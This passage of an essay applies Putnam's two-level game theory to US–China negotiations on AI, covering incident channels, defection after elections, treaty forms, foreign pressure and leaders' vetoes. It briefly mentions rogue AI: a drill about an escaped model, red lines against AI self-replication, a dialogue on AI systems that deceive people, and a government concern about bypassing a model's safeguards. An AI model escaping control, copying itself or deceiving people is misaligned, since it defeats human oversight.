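Negotiators can allow for these differences in win-set size by dividing an agreement into parts. The presidents could open an incident channel at once and leave compulsory testing to a separate text that needs an act of Congress. That text should state that neither country's duties begin until both have adopted the necessary domestic rules. Otherwise, one country's companies might have to comply while the other government was still writing its own rules.

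A practice incident would make the win-sets more visible. Each government would send the other a notice about an imaginary escaped model and record how long the reply took and which agencies had to approve it. Several slow replies would show that the negotiators could not yet deliver what they had promised, though a single slow reply would not prove that a security agency had objected. Asia Society recommends watching whether the Chinese delegation includes Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute on AI safety, as a sign of how China intends to approach the talks.

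Asia Society thinks the 2024 Geneva channel lapsed mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, and concludes that a channel between technical agencies would be more likely to survive a change of president. Chinese agencies that had worked with American testers for several years might also give Xi a reason to keep the channel open, though they could not stop him from closing it.

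The fear that only American companies would comply is a reason to include a release clause. Congress could make companies' duties lapse unless the president certifies every six months that China has allowed the agreed inspections. Chinese law could contain the same condition. This would free American companies from rules that China ignored, but a president who wanted to leave the agreement could refuse to certify. Giving the decision to a joint technical panel would make that harder, if the panel could see enough of both countries' data centres to judge compliance.

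## Involuntary defection and reversal after elections

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a president breaks an agreement because he no longer wants it, from involuntary defection, in which people at home will not let him keep it. Under an agreement to report escaped AI models, Trump would defect voluntarily if he decided not to tell China about an escape. The defection would be involuntary if he ordered officials to send a notice but the NSA or the company held back the facts.

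Governments can discourage voluntary defection by inspecting each other and threatening to stop cooperating. Neither helps much when a leader wants to keep a promise but has lost the vote on it. Consulting legislators before signing helps more, because it makes negotiators less likely to promise something that cannot pass.

At Bonn in 1978, the other leaders worried about whether Carter could deliver, not about whether he would cheat. Carter told reporters afterwards that each leader had been "careful not to promise more than he can deliver". In 1985–87 German officials similarly feared that the Reagan administration could not cut the American budget deficit even if it sincerely promised to.

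### Why a partner may not know the difference

When a leader breaks a promise, a foreign government may not be able to tell whether he was unable to keep it or changed his mind, since a leader who changed his mind has a reason to blame parliament. In 1969 Japan's prime minister, Sato Eisaku, promised President Richard Nixon that Japan would limit its textile exports to the United States. Japanese textile companies resisted, and the dispute lasted until 1971. Putnam treats Sato as unable to keep his promise, but Nixon thought Sato had gone back on his word.

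A leader's efforts to win approval are some evidence of sincerity. A leader who sends a bill to parliament, offers side payments to reluctant members and loses supporters over it probably wants the bill to pass. But a leader can submit a bill expecting it to fail. Putnam thinks concern for reputation limits this pretence, though he leaves open how far a country's reputation carries over to its negotiators.

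Putnam's distinction between voluntary and involuntary defection fits less well when one leader makes a promise and another inherits it. A new government may choose to break a promise it could keep. The defection is voluntary for the new leader, but the old leader could no more prevent it than a lost vote in parliament.

Suppose that in 2024 Chinese officials were certain that Biden would keep a promise on AI. Suppose they also gave the other party an even chance of winning the election, and thought a new president from that party would have a 60 percent chance of dropping the promise. The overall chance that the promise would be dropped would then be 30 percent, even though Biden was sincere. The officials would have a reason to offer less in return, or to wait until after the election.

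### The American Selling Price

From 1922 the United States calculated import duty on certain chemicals, mainly dyes, from the price of the competing American product. If a foreign dye cost $1 and the American one cost $2, a 40 percent duty came to 80 cents, or 80 percent of what the importer had paid. European governments wanted to end this practice, known as the American Selling Price, in the Kennedy Round of trade talks (1964 to 1967).

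Congress had authorised the American negotiators to cut tariffs but not to change this method of calculating them. In 1966 the Senate passed a resolution warning them against concessions that went beyond their authority. The negotiators agreed to abolish the method anyway, in a separate package that needed Congress's approval. The Europeans would make some of their cuts in chemical tariffs unconditionally and the rest only after Congress had approved the package.

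Congress never approved the package. American chemical companies lobbied against it, and bills to end the practice failed under Presidents Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon. The United States abolished the practice in a 1979 law that implemented the agreements from the next round of trade talks, on which Congress had promised a yes-or-no vote.

Putnam calls this a classic case of a negotiator being unable to guarantee ratification. Two presidents from different parties asked for the change, so it is hard to argue that the White House was only pretending to want it. But the negotiators knew they were taking a risk, and the Europeans had protected themselves by holding back part of their concessions. The United States also broke no legal duty, because the package had never taken effect.

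Once an agreement is in force, a government cannot use its own domestic law to excuse a breach under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If a president promised China inspections in a binding agreement and Congress then did not pass the necessary bill, the United States would be in breach, however hard the president had tried to get it passed.

### Washington's AI policy after January 2025

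Within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Revoking it changed domestic policy but did not break an international commitment, since the Bletchley Declaration had left each country to choose its own rules. However, the revocation removed a source of information that the United States could have used to keep later promises about AI incidents.

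Three weeks later, the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which 61 countries and blocs supported, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). The refusal did not break an earlier commitment, but other governments learned from it what to expect from Trump.

In another domestic change, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the administration narrowed the government's work on AI standards to cybersecurity and alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. But the centre kept testing models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreements with it.

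Later interference probably damaged CAISI's reliability as a partner for foreign testers more than its renaming did. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, according to Asia Society, officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

The Geneva channel, which Biden and Xi had agreed to open, comes closest to a broken international commitment. It met only once, in May 2024. A National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation. The envoy's post disappeared after Trump took office.

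The next US–China talks on AI came 28 months later, in September 2026. Biden was president for the first eight of those months, so the change of president cannot explain why the two governments did not arrange a second round before January 2025. Asia Society blames the lapse on the absence of technical agencies from the talks, and that absence may explain why nobody in Washington fought to keep the channel. Neither government is known to have promised a date for a second round, so it is more accurate to say that the channel lapsed than that Trump broke an agreement.

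None of these four changes was an involuntary defection, because Trump could have continued all four policies and chose not to. Chinese officials might still have concluded, as they might from a broken promise, that an American policy on AI may last only as long as the president who made it is in office.

### What survived the change of president

Trump is not known to have repudiated the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Its informality may have helped it last, because a new president had no office to close, budget to cut or document to withdraw from. Keeping it also didn't require the United States to give up anything its commanders wanted.

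The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 may have renewed the Lima statement without mentioning it. Launching a nuclear weapon is a major military action by any definition, so it falls under even the narrower of the two rules that Bessent described. If the understanding did renew the statement, Trump has now made his own promise on the subject. Bessent also said that AI competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding, AsiaOne reported.

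The broader rule may be harder to keep than the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons. Commanders have little reason to let software decide on a nuclear strike, but they may have strong reasons to let it choose targets for drones or intercept missiles faster than a human can. A future president who found the rule inconvenient could drop or reinterpret it without giving notice.

Leaders can maintain a pledge of this kind for decades by repeating it, partly because it requires so little of them. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Biden and Vladimir Putin repeated the statement in 2021, and Trump, Xi and Putin did so in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. But Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three leaders announced no arms-control commitments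 and set no date for the promised talks on nuclear risks.

Some contacts between experts survived because they did not depend on either government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 12 rounds of talks on AI since October 2019, funded by private foundations. They published a shared glossary of AI terms in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. A China Focus essay contrasts these talks with official cooperation on climate change, which shrank when presidents stopped supporting it. But the experts cannot commit their governments to anything, and the essay concedes that their work seldom reaches policymakers.

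The same essay expressed doubt that Trump's administration would ever create a bilateral framework on AI, but in September 2026 the administration announced a dialogue and an incident channel. A government that abandons its predecessor's policy may later return to something similar, though the time in between is lost.

### Britain after its 2024 election

Britain shows that a new party in power need not reverse AI policy. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023 and created Britain's AI Safety Institute. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. That September it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which British officials had helped negotiate under the Conservatives.

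Labour did change some domestic plans. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that Sunak's government had announced, though it later revived the largest, a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris declaration and renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris AI summit and dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, although Britain had largely continued its previous government's policy. Refusing to sign or renaming an institute is therefore weak evidence that a government is abandoning its commitments. Whether the institutes keep their staff, their access to models and their foreign contacts is better evidence. The British institute still tests leading models before release.

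One likely reason for the continuity is that the two British parties disagreed less about AI than Trump and Biden did. The institute had also recruited technical experts whom a new government would have struggled to replace. Neither explanation helps much in predicting how Britain would treat a costly promise, such as a pause that hurt its own companies.

### How a president can undo each kind of agreement

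The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, several members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Presidents have since left treaties on their own authority.

| Form | How a president can end it | What may outlast the president's decision | Example |
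|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | By giving the notice that the treaty requires | Laws that Congress passed to carry it out | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, ended in 2002 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Usually by notice, though lawyers dispute whether Congress must agree | The law that approved it, until Congress repeals it | UNESCO membership, approved by both houses in 1946 and ended in 1984 |
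| Sole executive agreement | By notice, or as the agreement provides | Little, unless Congress has also legislated | Paris climate agreement, left in 2020 and again in 2026 |
| Political commitment | By saying so, or simply by ignoring it | Only habits and political expectations | Iran nuclear deal, left in 2018 |

A treaty is harder to approve than the other forms of agreement but not much harder for a president to leave. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it with six months' notice. Congress can try to prevent such exits. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but it is uncertain whether a court would enforce it.

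Political commitments don't require a ratification vote, but opponents can easily reverse them once in office. In March 2015, while Obama was still negotiating a nuclear deal with Iran, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump later withdrew the United States from the deal.

An agreement that is easier to adopt can be the better choice even if it is also easier to reverse. Suppose a treaty on AI testing has a 20 percent chance of approval and, once approved, a 90 percent chance of surviving the next change of president. The chance that it will be in force afterwards is 18 percent. For a political commitment with the same terms that is certain to be made but has an even chance of surviving, the figure is 50 percent. The treaty becomes the better choice only if its chance of approval exceeds about 56 percent.

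This comparison probably overstates what the treaty form adds. A text that can win two-thirds of the Senate already has supporters in both parties, who might have protected it whatever its form. Carter signed the Algiers Accords, a sole executive agreement, on 19 January 1981, his last full day in office. Iran released its American hostages the next day, so Reagan could have kept the benefit and refused to return Iranian assets. After a review, he carried out the agreement, which also gave American companies a tribunal where they could claim money from Iran.

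### Laws, sponsors and agency routines

Legislation best protects the domestic half of an agreement. If Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents to the government, a new president could not abolish the duty without another act of Congress, but could still enforce it weakly or refuse to pass the reports on to China. As Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis*, the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so no American law supports the incident channel.

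Sponsors from both parties can protect a programme through several elections. In 1991 the Democratic senator Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar won approval for American money to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Presidents from both parties continued the work in Russia for two decades, until the Russian government declined to renew the old arrangement. But the programme destroyed a rival's weapons without limiting American ones, and an AI agreement that restrained American companies would be harder to defend for so long.

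Routine work between agencies can also outlast a political quarrel. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under a simpler 1988 agreement. According to Asia Society, American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and this work continued under Trump. This protection is limited, because a White House can paralyse an agency without abolishing it, as the interference at CAISI shows. The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it depends on Bessent's small staff at the Treasury, which may leave with him.

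### Staged obligations and exit clauses

Governments can limit their losses by exchanging concessions in steps, as the Europeans did over the American Selling Price. If each country delivers a quarter of its promised concessions at a time, a partner that defects after the first exchange can get only the next quarter without reciprocating. This works badly when the concession is knowledge, because a country can stop sending incident reports but cannot take back a testing method or a software flaw that it has already disclosed.

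More stages also give domestic opponents more chances to cause delay. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, a political commitment under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for yearly shipments of fuel oil and, later, two power reactors. Less than three weeks later, Republicans won control of Congress, and many of them disliked the deal. Money for the oil was often short, shipments arrived late, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. North Korea was meanwhile working secretly on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed after the United States confronted it in 2002. North Korea could blame American bad faith for delays that Congress had helped to cause, while Americans could point to North Korea's own cheating.

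An agreement can also set the terms for its own ending. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model, with China and the NATO countries as members, and recommends that it last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

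Finke would also let a country withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up, members would have time to leave and respond. Only 28 percent of a sample of 86 agreements had shorter notice periods. Without a capable outsider, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

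An exit clause makes it easier for a government to join, since its view of AI may change quickly, but a new president hostile to the cap could also use it. Under similar clauses in arms treaties, each country judges for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. Having to explain the decision may embarrass a president but won't prevent withdrawal. If the agreement had no exit clause, the Vienna Convention would normally allow withdrawal only if every member consented, the members had intended to permit it, or the nature of the treaty implied such a right. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke thinks a rival outside the agreement might qualify, but an election almost certainly would not.

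The five-year limit would also let a hostile government end the cap without withdrawing, by refusing to accept any conditions or extension and letting the cap expire. This would be harder if the cap continued unless the members voted to end it, but legislators would then be more reluctant to approve the agreement. Finke suggests a possible compromise in which the consent of a chosen group of members would be enough to move to the next phase. The United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to that group, so either could still block the move.

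Any five-year period includes an American presidential election, and a five-year agreement could expire just after a new president takes office. New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, 16 days after Biden's inauguration. He extended it two days before the deadline, which was possible because Russia agreed and the treaty allowed an extension without another Senate vote. A five-year cap on AI training that began in February 2028 would expire in February 2033, also within weeks of an inauguration. Negotiators could avoid this timing by choosing an end date in the second or third year of a presidential term, when officials have had time to learn the subject and the next election is not yet close.

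## Reverberation: foreign influence on domestic debate

Reverberation occurs when pressure or persuasion from abroad changes domestic preferences. Putnam saw it at the 1978 Bonn summit, where a German supporter of economic stimulus welcomed foreign demands as a "tailwind" that helped him against domestic opponents. Another German, who had been reluctant, said he was persuaded because even the cautious Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central bankers, supported the idea.

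Coercion, by contrast, makes refusing a treaty more harmful. In the earlier inspection example, the limit under the 67-vote rule rose from 68 to 78 whether legislators came to like inspections more or came to fear having no treaty. Chinese engineers could make American legislators like inspections more by convincing them that inspections would expose few secrets. China could make them fear having no treaty by threatening to cut off rare-earth exports, but the added support would disappear when the threat did. If legislators instead took the engineers for spies and each wanted five points less inspection than before, the limit would drop from 68 to 58.

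Governments can imitate foreign laws without any negotiation, as South Korea did when it borrowed ideas from the EU's AI Act for its own AI law, passed in December 2024.

Positive reverberation widens a win-set, while negative reverberation shrinks it by discrediting the policy's domestic supporters. Putnam expected pressure to backfire more often when the public sees its source as an adversary, and expected persuasion to work better between close partners and on economic questions than on military ones. All these conditions make it hard for the United States and China to persuade each other about AI. He also thought negative reverberation was rarer, because governments avoid pressure they expect to backfire. If so, the recorded cases make foreign pressure look more effective than it would be if governments used it freely.

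It is also hard to tell whether foreign pressure persuades domestic groups or gives them an excuse for what they already wanted. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund's negotiator consulted Italian unions and left-wing leaders, then redesigned an austerity plan around long-term investment. The Communists supported it for a while. Putnam presents this as an outsider winning over domestic opponents, but he also cites the scholar Luigi Spaventa, who argued that the unions and Communists had favoured austerity all along and found the Fund's demands useful for managing their own members.

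### Soviet and Western scientists

From 1957, Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences. In 1964 two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued there that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin still told American leaders that defence was moral. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

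The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that meetings between American and Soviet scientists helped to change Soviet policy on missile defense. Senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences attended and could take the arguments against missile defense to the leadership. But the Soviet Union also had other reasons to sign the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Its own system around Moscow was expensive and unreliable, and the United States was starting to build a better one.

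A case from 1986 shows more clearly how foreign influence can reach a decision-maker. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, arranged for an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to install earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The project showed that Soviet leaders would admit American monitors, two years before the official experiment there. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1985, but President Ronald Reagan refused to join the moratorium, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987.

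Gorbachev may have listened to Velikhov because he already wanted a test ban, in which case the scientists gave him more a practical method than a new aim. Much of the evidence also comes from participants, who have reason to remember their work as important. Evangelista's most useful finding for AI is that Soviet scientists found it hard to reach the top leader, but policy could change quickly once they did. American scientists could reach officials and legislators easily, but had to persuade many more of them.

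### AI researchers as a transnational coalition

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, convened by the US-based Safe AI Forum, are the closest counterpart to Pugwash. China Focus lists five sessions between October 2023 and early 2026. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. A session in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

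Some participants advise their governments, so they have a way to reach officials. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 shares several of the Beijing statement's concerns. But many other people were giving the same warnings by then, so the resemblance does not show where Chinese officials got these concerns.

Contacts continued in 2026, when the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University on 10 March to compare domestic rules for frontier models. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in October a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters and met other technology companies in New York and Washington. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States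 did. That question concerns China's win-set, and while Concordia can describe the debate in Beijing, it can't answer for the security ministry.

China Focus explains why such research seldom changes policy. In the United States, private foundations pay for the dialogues, while the think tanks that brief Congress specialise in competition with China and have little contact with the people who take part in them. Chinese institutes are closer to their government and have more influence on it, but this closeness makes Americans wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or an official one.

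### Sanders's guests from Beijing

On 29 April 2026, two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public discussion at the Capitol on whether AI threatened human survival. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, took part with two academics from North American universities, Max Tegmark and David Krueger.

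According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue rejected the idea of a race between the two countries and proposed "safe zones" where they could work on safety despite their rivalry. His institute's account, I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), adds that the zones could include shared monitoring of risks and mutual recognition of standards.

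Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Fox News (2026) pointed out that Xue chaired an expert committee backed by China's science ministry, that Zeng had ties to the committee, and that both favoured a larger Chinese role in writing global rules. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) went much further, suggesting that Beijing was working through Sanders to stop American data centres.

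The guests' committee posts are good evidence that they had official connections and might repeat official views, but very weak evidence that Beijing directed Sanders. He announced his bill to halt data-centre construction on 25 March, five weeks before the event, and the Examiner cites no instruction or payment from China.

Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) quotes Sanders's reply that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. In July, former American officials defended government talks on different grounds, telling Chow that the talks gave Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a strong argument for listening to Chinese experts in private, but it is less helpful to Sanders, who gave them a public platform.

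The event probably changed few minds in either direction. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists. Sanders himself said there that AI safety already seemed to be on the summit agenda, so the discussion did not put it there. Despite his objection, Bessent was leading the American side in AI talks with China by September. He apparently objected to Sanders's choice of guests and aims, not to all contact with Beijing.

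### The same accusation in both countries

When current and former employees of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, critics in each country said the other would benefit. Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said only China was happy about it. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks took the absence of similar groups in China as a sign that the American campaign was manufactured. In Beijing, a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering", and the Global Times described a hidden American plan to hold back Chinese AI.

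Sacks's comparison ignores how hard it is to organise any independent campaign in China. Researchers there do study the most serious dangers. Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) mentions the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework of warning thresholds and red lines, but finds that the safety research community has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. American warnings may make the researchers' work harder. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that talk of an AI apocalypse strikes many Chinese people as remote and distinctly Western. Anthropic, whose chief executive issued one of the best-known warnings, also supports tighter limits on chips for China.

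Reagan made a similar charge in October 1982, when he said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating supporters of a nuclear weapons freeze. The Soviet-backed World Peace Council had funded some Western peace groups. But Siegel notes that the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Soviet agents had no significant influence on the freeze movement. Evidence of foreign funding does not prove foreign influence.

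### American pressure on the EU AI Act

American officials pressed the EU to weaken its AI rules throughout 2025. Vice-President JD Vance tried to persuade Europeans at the Paris summit in February, saying that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In April the US mission in Brussels objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August Trump used coercion, threatening tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

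Many Europeans already wanted a delay. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in major parts of the Act. The technical standards companies needed to comply with the "high-risk" rules were also late. The European Commission refused a pause in July but proposed delaying the high-risk rules on 19 November, a day after France and Germany publicly asked for a postponement. In May 2026, negotiators for the Council and Parliament agreed on fixed new dates.

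| Date | What applies under the AI Act, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models, including frontier models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, originally due in August 2026 |
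| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts, originally due in August 2027 |

American and European pressure both grew between July and November, so the timing of the delay does not show which mattered more. The choice of which rules to delay is better evidence. The duties at issue in the April objection, which fall mainly on American developers, began on schedule. The EU postponed rules that worried European manufacturers and employers and that still lacked standards. European demands therefore explain the delay better, although the Commission may have softened the code of practice in response to American pressure.

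American pressure also let opponents of the delay accuse the Commission of giving in to Trump. A French minister who wanted more time for French companies then had to explain why the delay was not an American demand.

### Chip controls and the three-week cutoff

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022, as its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan shows. But Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's better products, so officials who wanted them to buy Chinese chips were asking them to accept a disadvantage. The American controls made foreign supply unreliable, which gave those officials a much stronger case and made self-reliance more popular. The controls also made self-reliance harder to achieve, because they denied Chinese factories the best chipmaking machines.

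The tone of foreign statements also mattered. After the Trump administration agreed to license H20 sales in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China would not get America's best, second-best or even third-best products, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Chinese officials also had security objections, but Lutnick had publicly confirmed what advocates of self-reliance were saying.

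In a September 2026 essay that Lee describes, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, proposed stronger domestic technology as one answer to AI risk. The same month, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote that the best AI should be open and cheap for everyone and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. His post went viral, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Both men see dependence on American companies as a problem, though Chen wants more state control and Liu wants open access.

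American allies had their own shock on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It was the first reported export control on specific AI models, and the government was apparently worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models marks*). The restrictions ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

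Europeans who wanted independence from American technology immediately cited the cutoff to support their case. The European AI Forum, whose members would benefit from more spending on European AI, demanded an immediate summit on sovereignty. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described the cutoff as a wake-up call. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they were dependent but had "never really felt" it.

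The Commission had released its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order, so the cutoff did not create the policy. But it gave the package's supporters a vivid example, and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen used it to urge swift adoption, China Daily (2026) reported. European experts still disagreed about the remedy. Some called for huge joint investments, while others argued that Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, The Decoder reported.

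These two remedies point towards different international agreements. Europeans who want guaranteed access might accept common testing rules in return for an American promise not to cut them off again. Those who want independence might reject the same deal because it would prolong their reliance on American models. Virkkunen argued for both sovereignty and international cooperation on powerful models, so the cutoff did not simply turn Europeans against an agreement.

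### When foreign pressure helps an agreement

Outside pressure works best when an influential domestic group already wants the policy and needs only a little more support. Such a group backed the delay to the AI Act. In Washington and Beijing, no group influential enough to win the decision yet supports a complete halt to frontier training, so foreign appeals for a halt are likely to achieve less than appeals for incident reporting.

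How a foreign request is received depends as much on who makes it as on what it asks. American senators could cite a British testing institute's support for inspections more safely than praise from China's foreign ministry, and Chinese researchers could cite an incident at a Chinese company more safely than a warning from Anthropic. A request is also easier to defend at home if the foreigners making it accept the same limit. If the United States asks China to slow down while promising to outpace it, Chinese supporters of restraint have little evidence of American restraint to show their colleagues.

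Private contact avoids some of the backlash, but it cannot build public support, and a secret meeting that leaks looks worse than an open one. Scientists could reduce this risk by publishing who attended, who paid and what they agreed on, while keeping individual remarks confidential. Legislators could then use the technical findings without having to defend an unexplained meeting with Beijing.

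## Heads of government as promoters and spoilers

An agreement can fail because a head of government does not want it, even if it has a willing foreign partner and enough votes at home. Putnam therefore goes beyond his basic model to consider leaders' own interests.

Leaders may hope that an agreement, or a result such as faster growth, will make them more popular. They may want foreign demands to help them win an argument at home, as Schmidt did in 1978. Or they may believe the agreement is good for the country, which Putnam thinks best explains Carter's efforts for the Panama Canal treaties. When these motives conflict, Putnam expects domestic politics to come first, because leaders usually depend on it to stay in office.

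Leaders can gain popularity without reaching an agreement. A summit gives a leader good publicity even if little comes of it, and Putnam notes that leaders sometimes gain support by loudly rejecting an offer.

### The leader's veto

A chief negotiator can refuse a deal that everyone else would accept. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted those reservations. But President Woodrow Wilson told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." In March 1920, after Wilson had urged Democrats to oppose the treaty with reservations, the Senate voted 49 to 35 in favor, seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

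A leader may also refuse a deal because its supporters are not his own. Putnam imagines a trade agreement that helps Silicon Valley and hurts the steel town of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Ronald Reagan could have accepted it easily, since he had no hope of winning the steelworkers' votes, but Walter Mondale, his Democratic opponent in 1984, would have lost voters he needed.

If a leader would lose his job for rejecting a popular agreement, and the other side knows it, the other side can ask for more. Putnam thinks discontent over the Vietnam War affected the terms Richard Nixon's government accepted in Paris. China has less of this leverage over Trump, because the US Constitution bars him from being elected again.

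### Leaders who disagree with their constituents

In his introduction to *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, Andrew Moravcsik classified leaders by comparing their preferences with their constituents'. He called a leader who is more willing to agree than their constituents a "dove", one who is less willing a "hawk", and one whose preferences are close to theirs an "agent". In the inspection example, suppose the Senate would approve an inspection intensity of up to 68 and the foreign partner needs at least 60.

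| Leader | Highest intensity the leader would accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 90 | 60 to 68, unless the leader can win over more senators |
| Agent | 68 | 60 to 68 |
| Hawk | 50 | None, although the Senate would approve 60 to 68 |

A hawkish president can therefore block an agreement alone, while a dovish one still needs the senators' support to conclude one. Whether a president is a hawk or a dove also depends on the issue. Trump is a dove on chips, because he has been more willing than many members of Congress to sell them to China.

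Trump looks more like a hawk on limits to AI. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. But the poll did not include a question about an agreement with China, so it does not show that voters would ratify one.

### Can only a hawk make peace?

"Hawk" usually means someone who takes a hard line against a foreign rival. Nixon had built his career on anticommunism before he visited Beijing in 1972, and people have argued ever since that only a president with that record could have gone.

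The argument is that voters cannot judge a deal with a rival very well themselves and lack the president's secret information about it, so they rely on his reputation. A hawk would normally oppose a risky deal, so voters can take his support as a sign that this one is safe. They learn little from a dove's support, because he might favour even a risky deal. The hawk's usual allies then trust him, and the doves in the other party like the policy anyway.

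Each step can fail. A hawk may have another reason to want the deal, such as trade or his place in history, and his allies may desert him. John Ashbrook, a conservative congressman, ran against Nixon in the 1972 Republican primaries partly because of the China visit, though he won only about a tenth of the vote in New Hampshire. If hawks made peace regularly, voters would stop regarding them as hawks.

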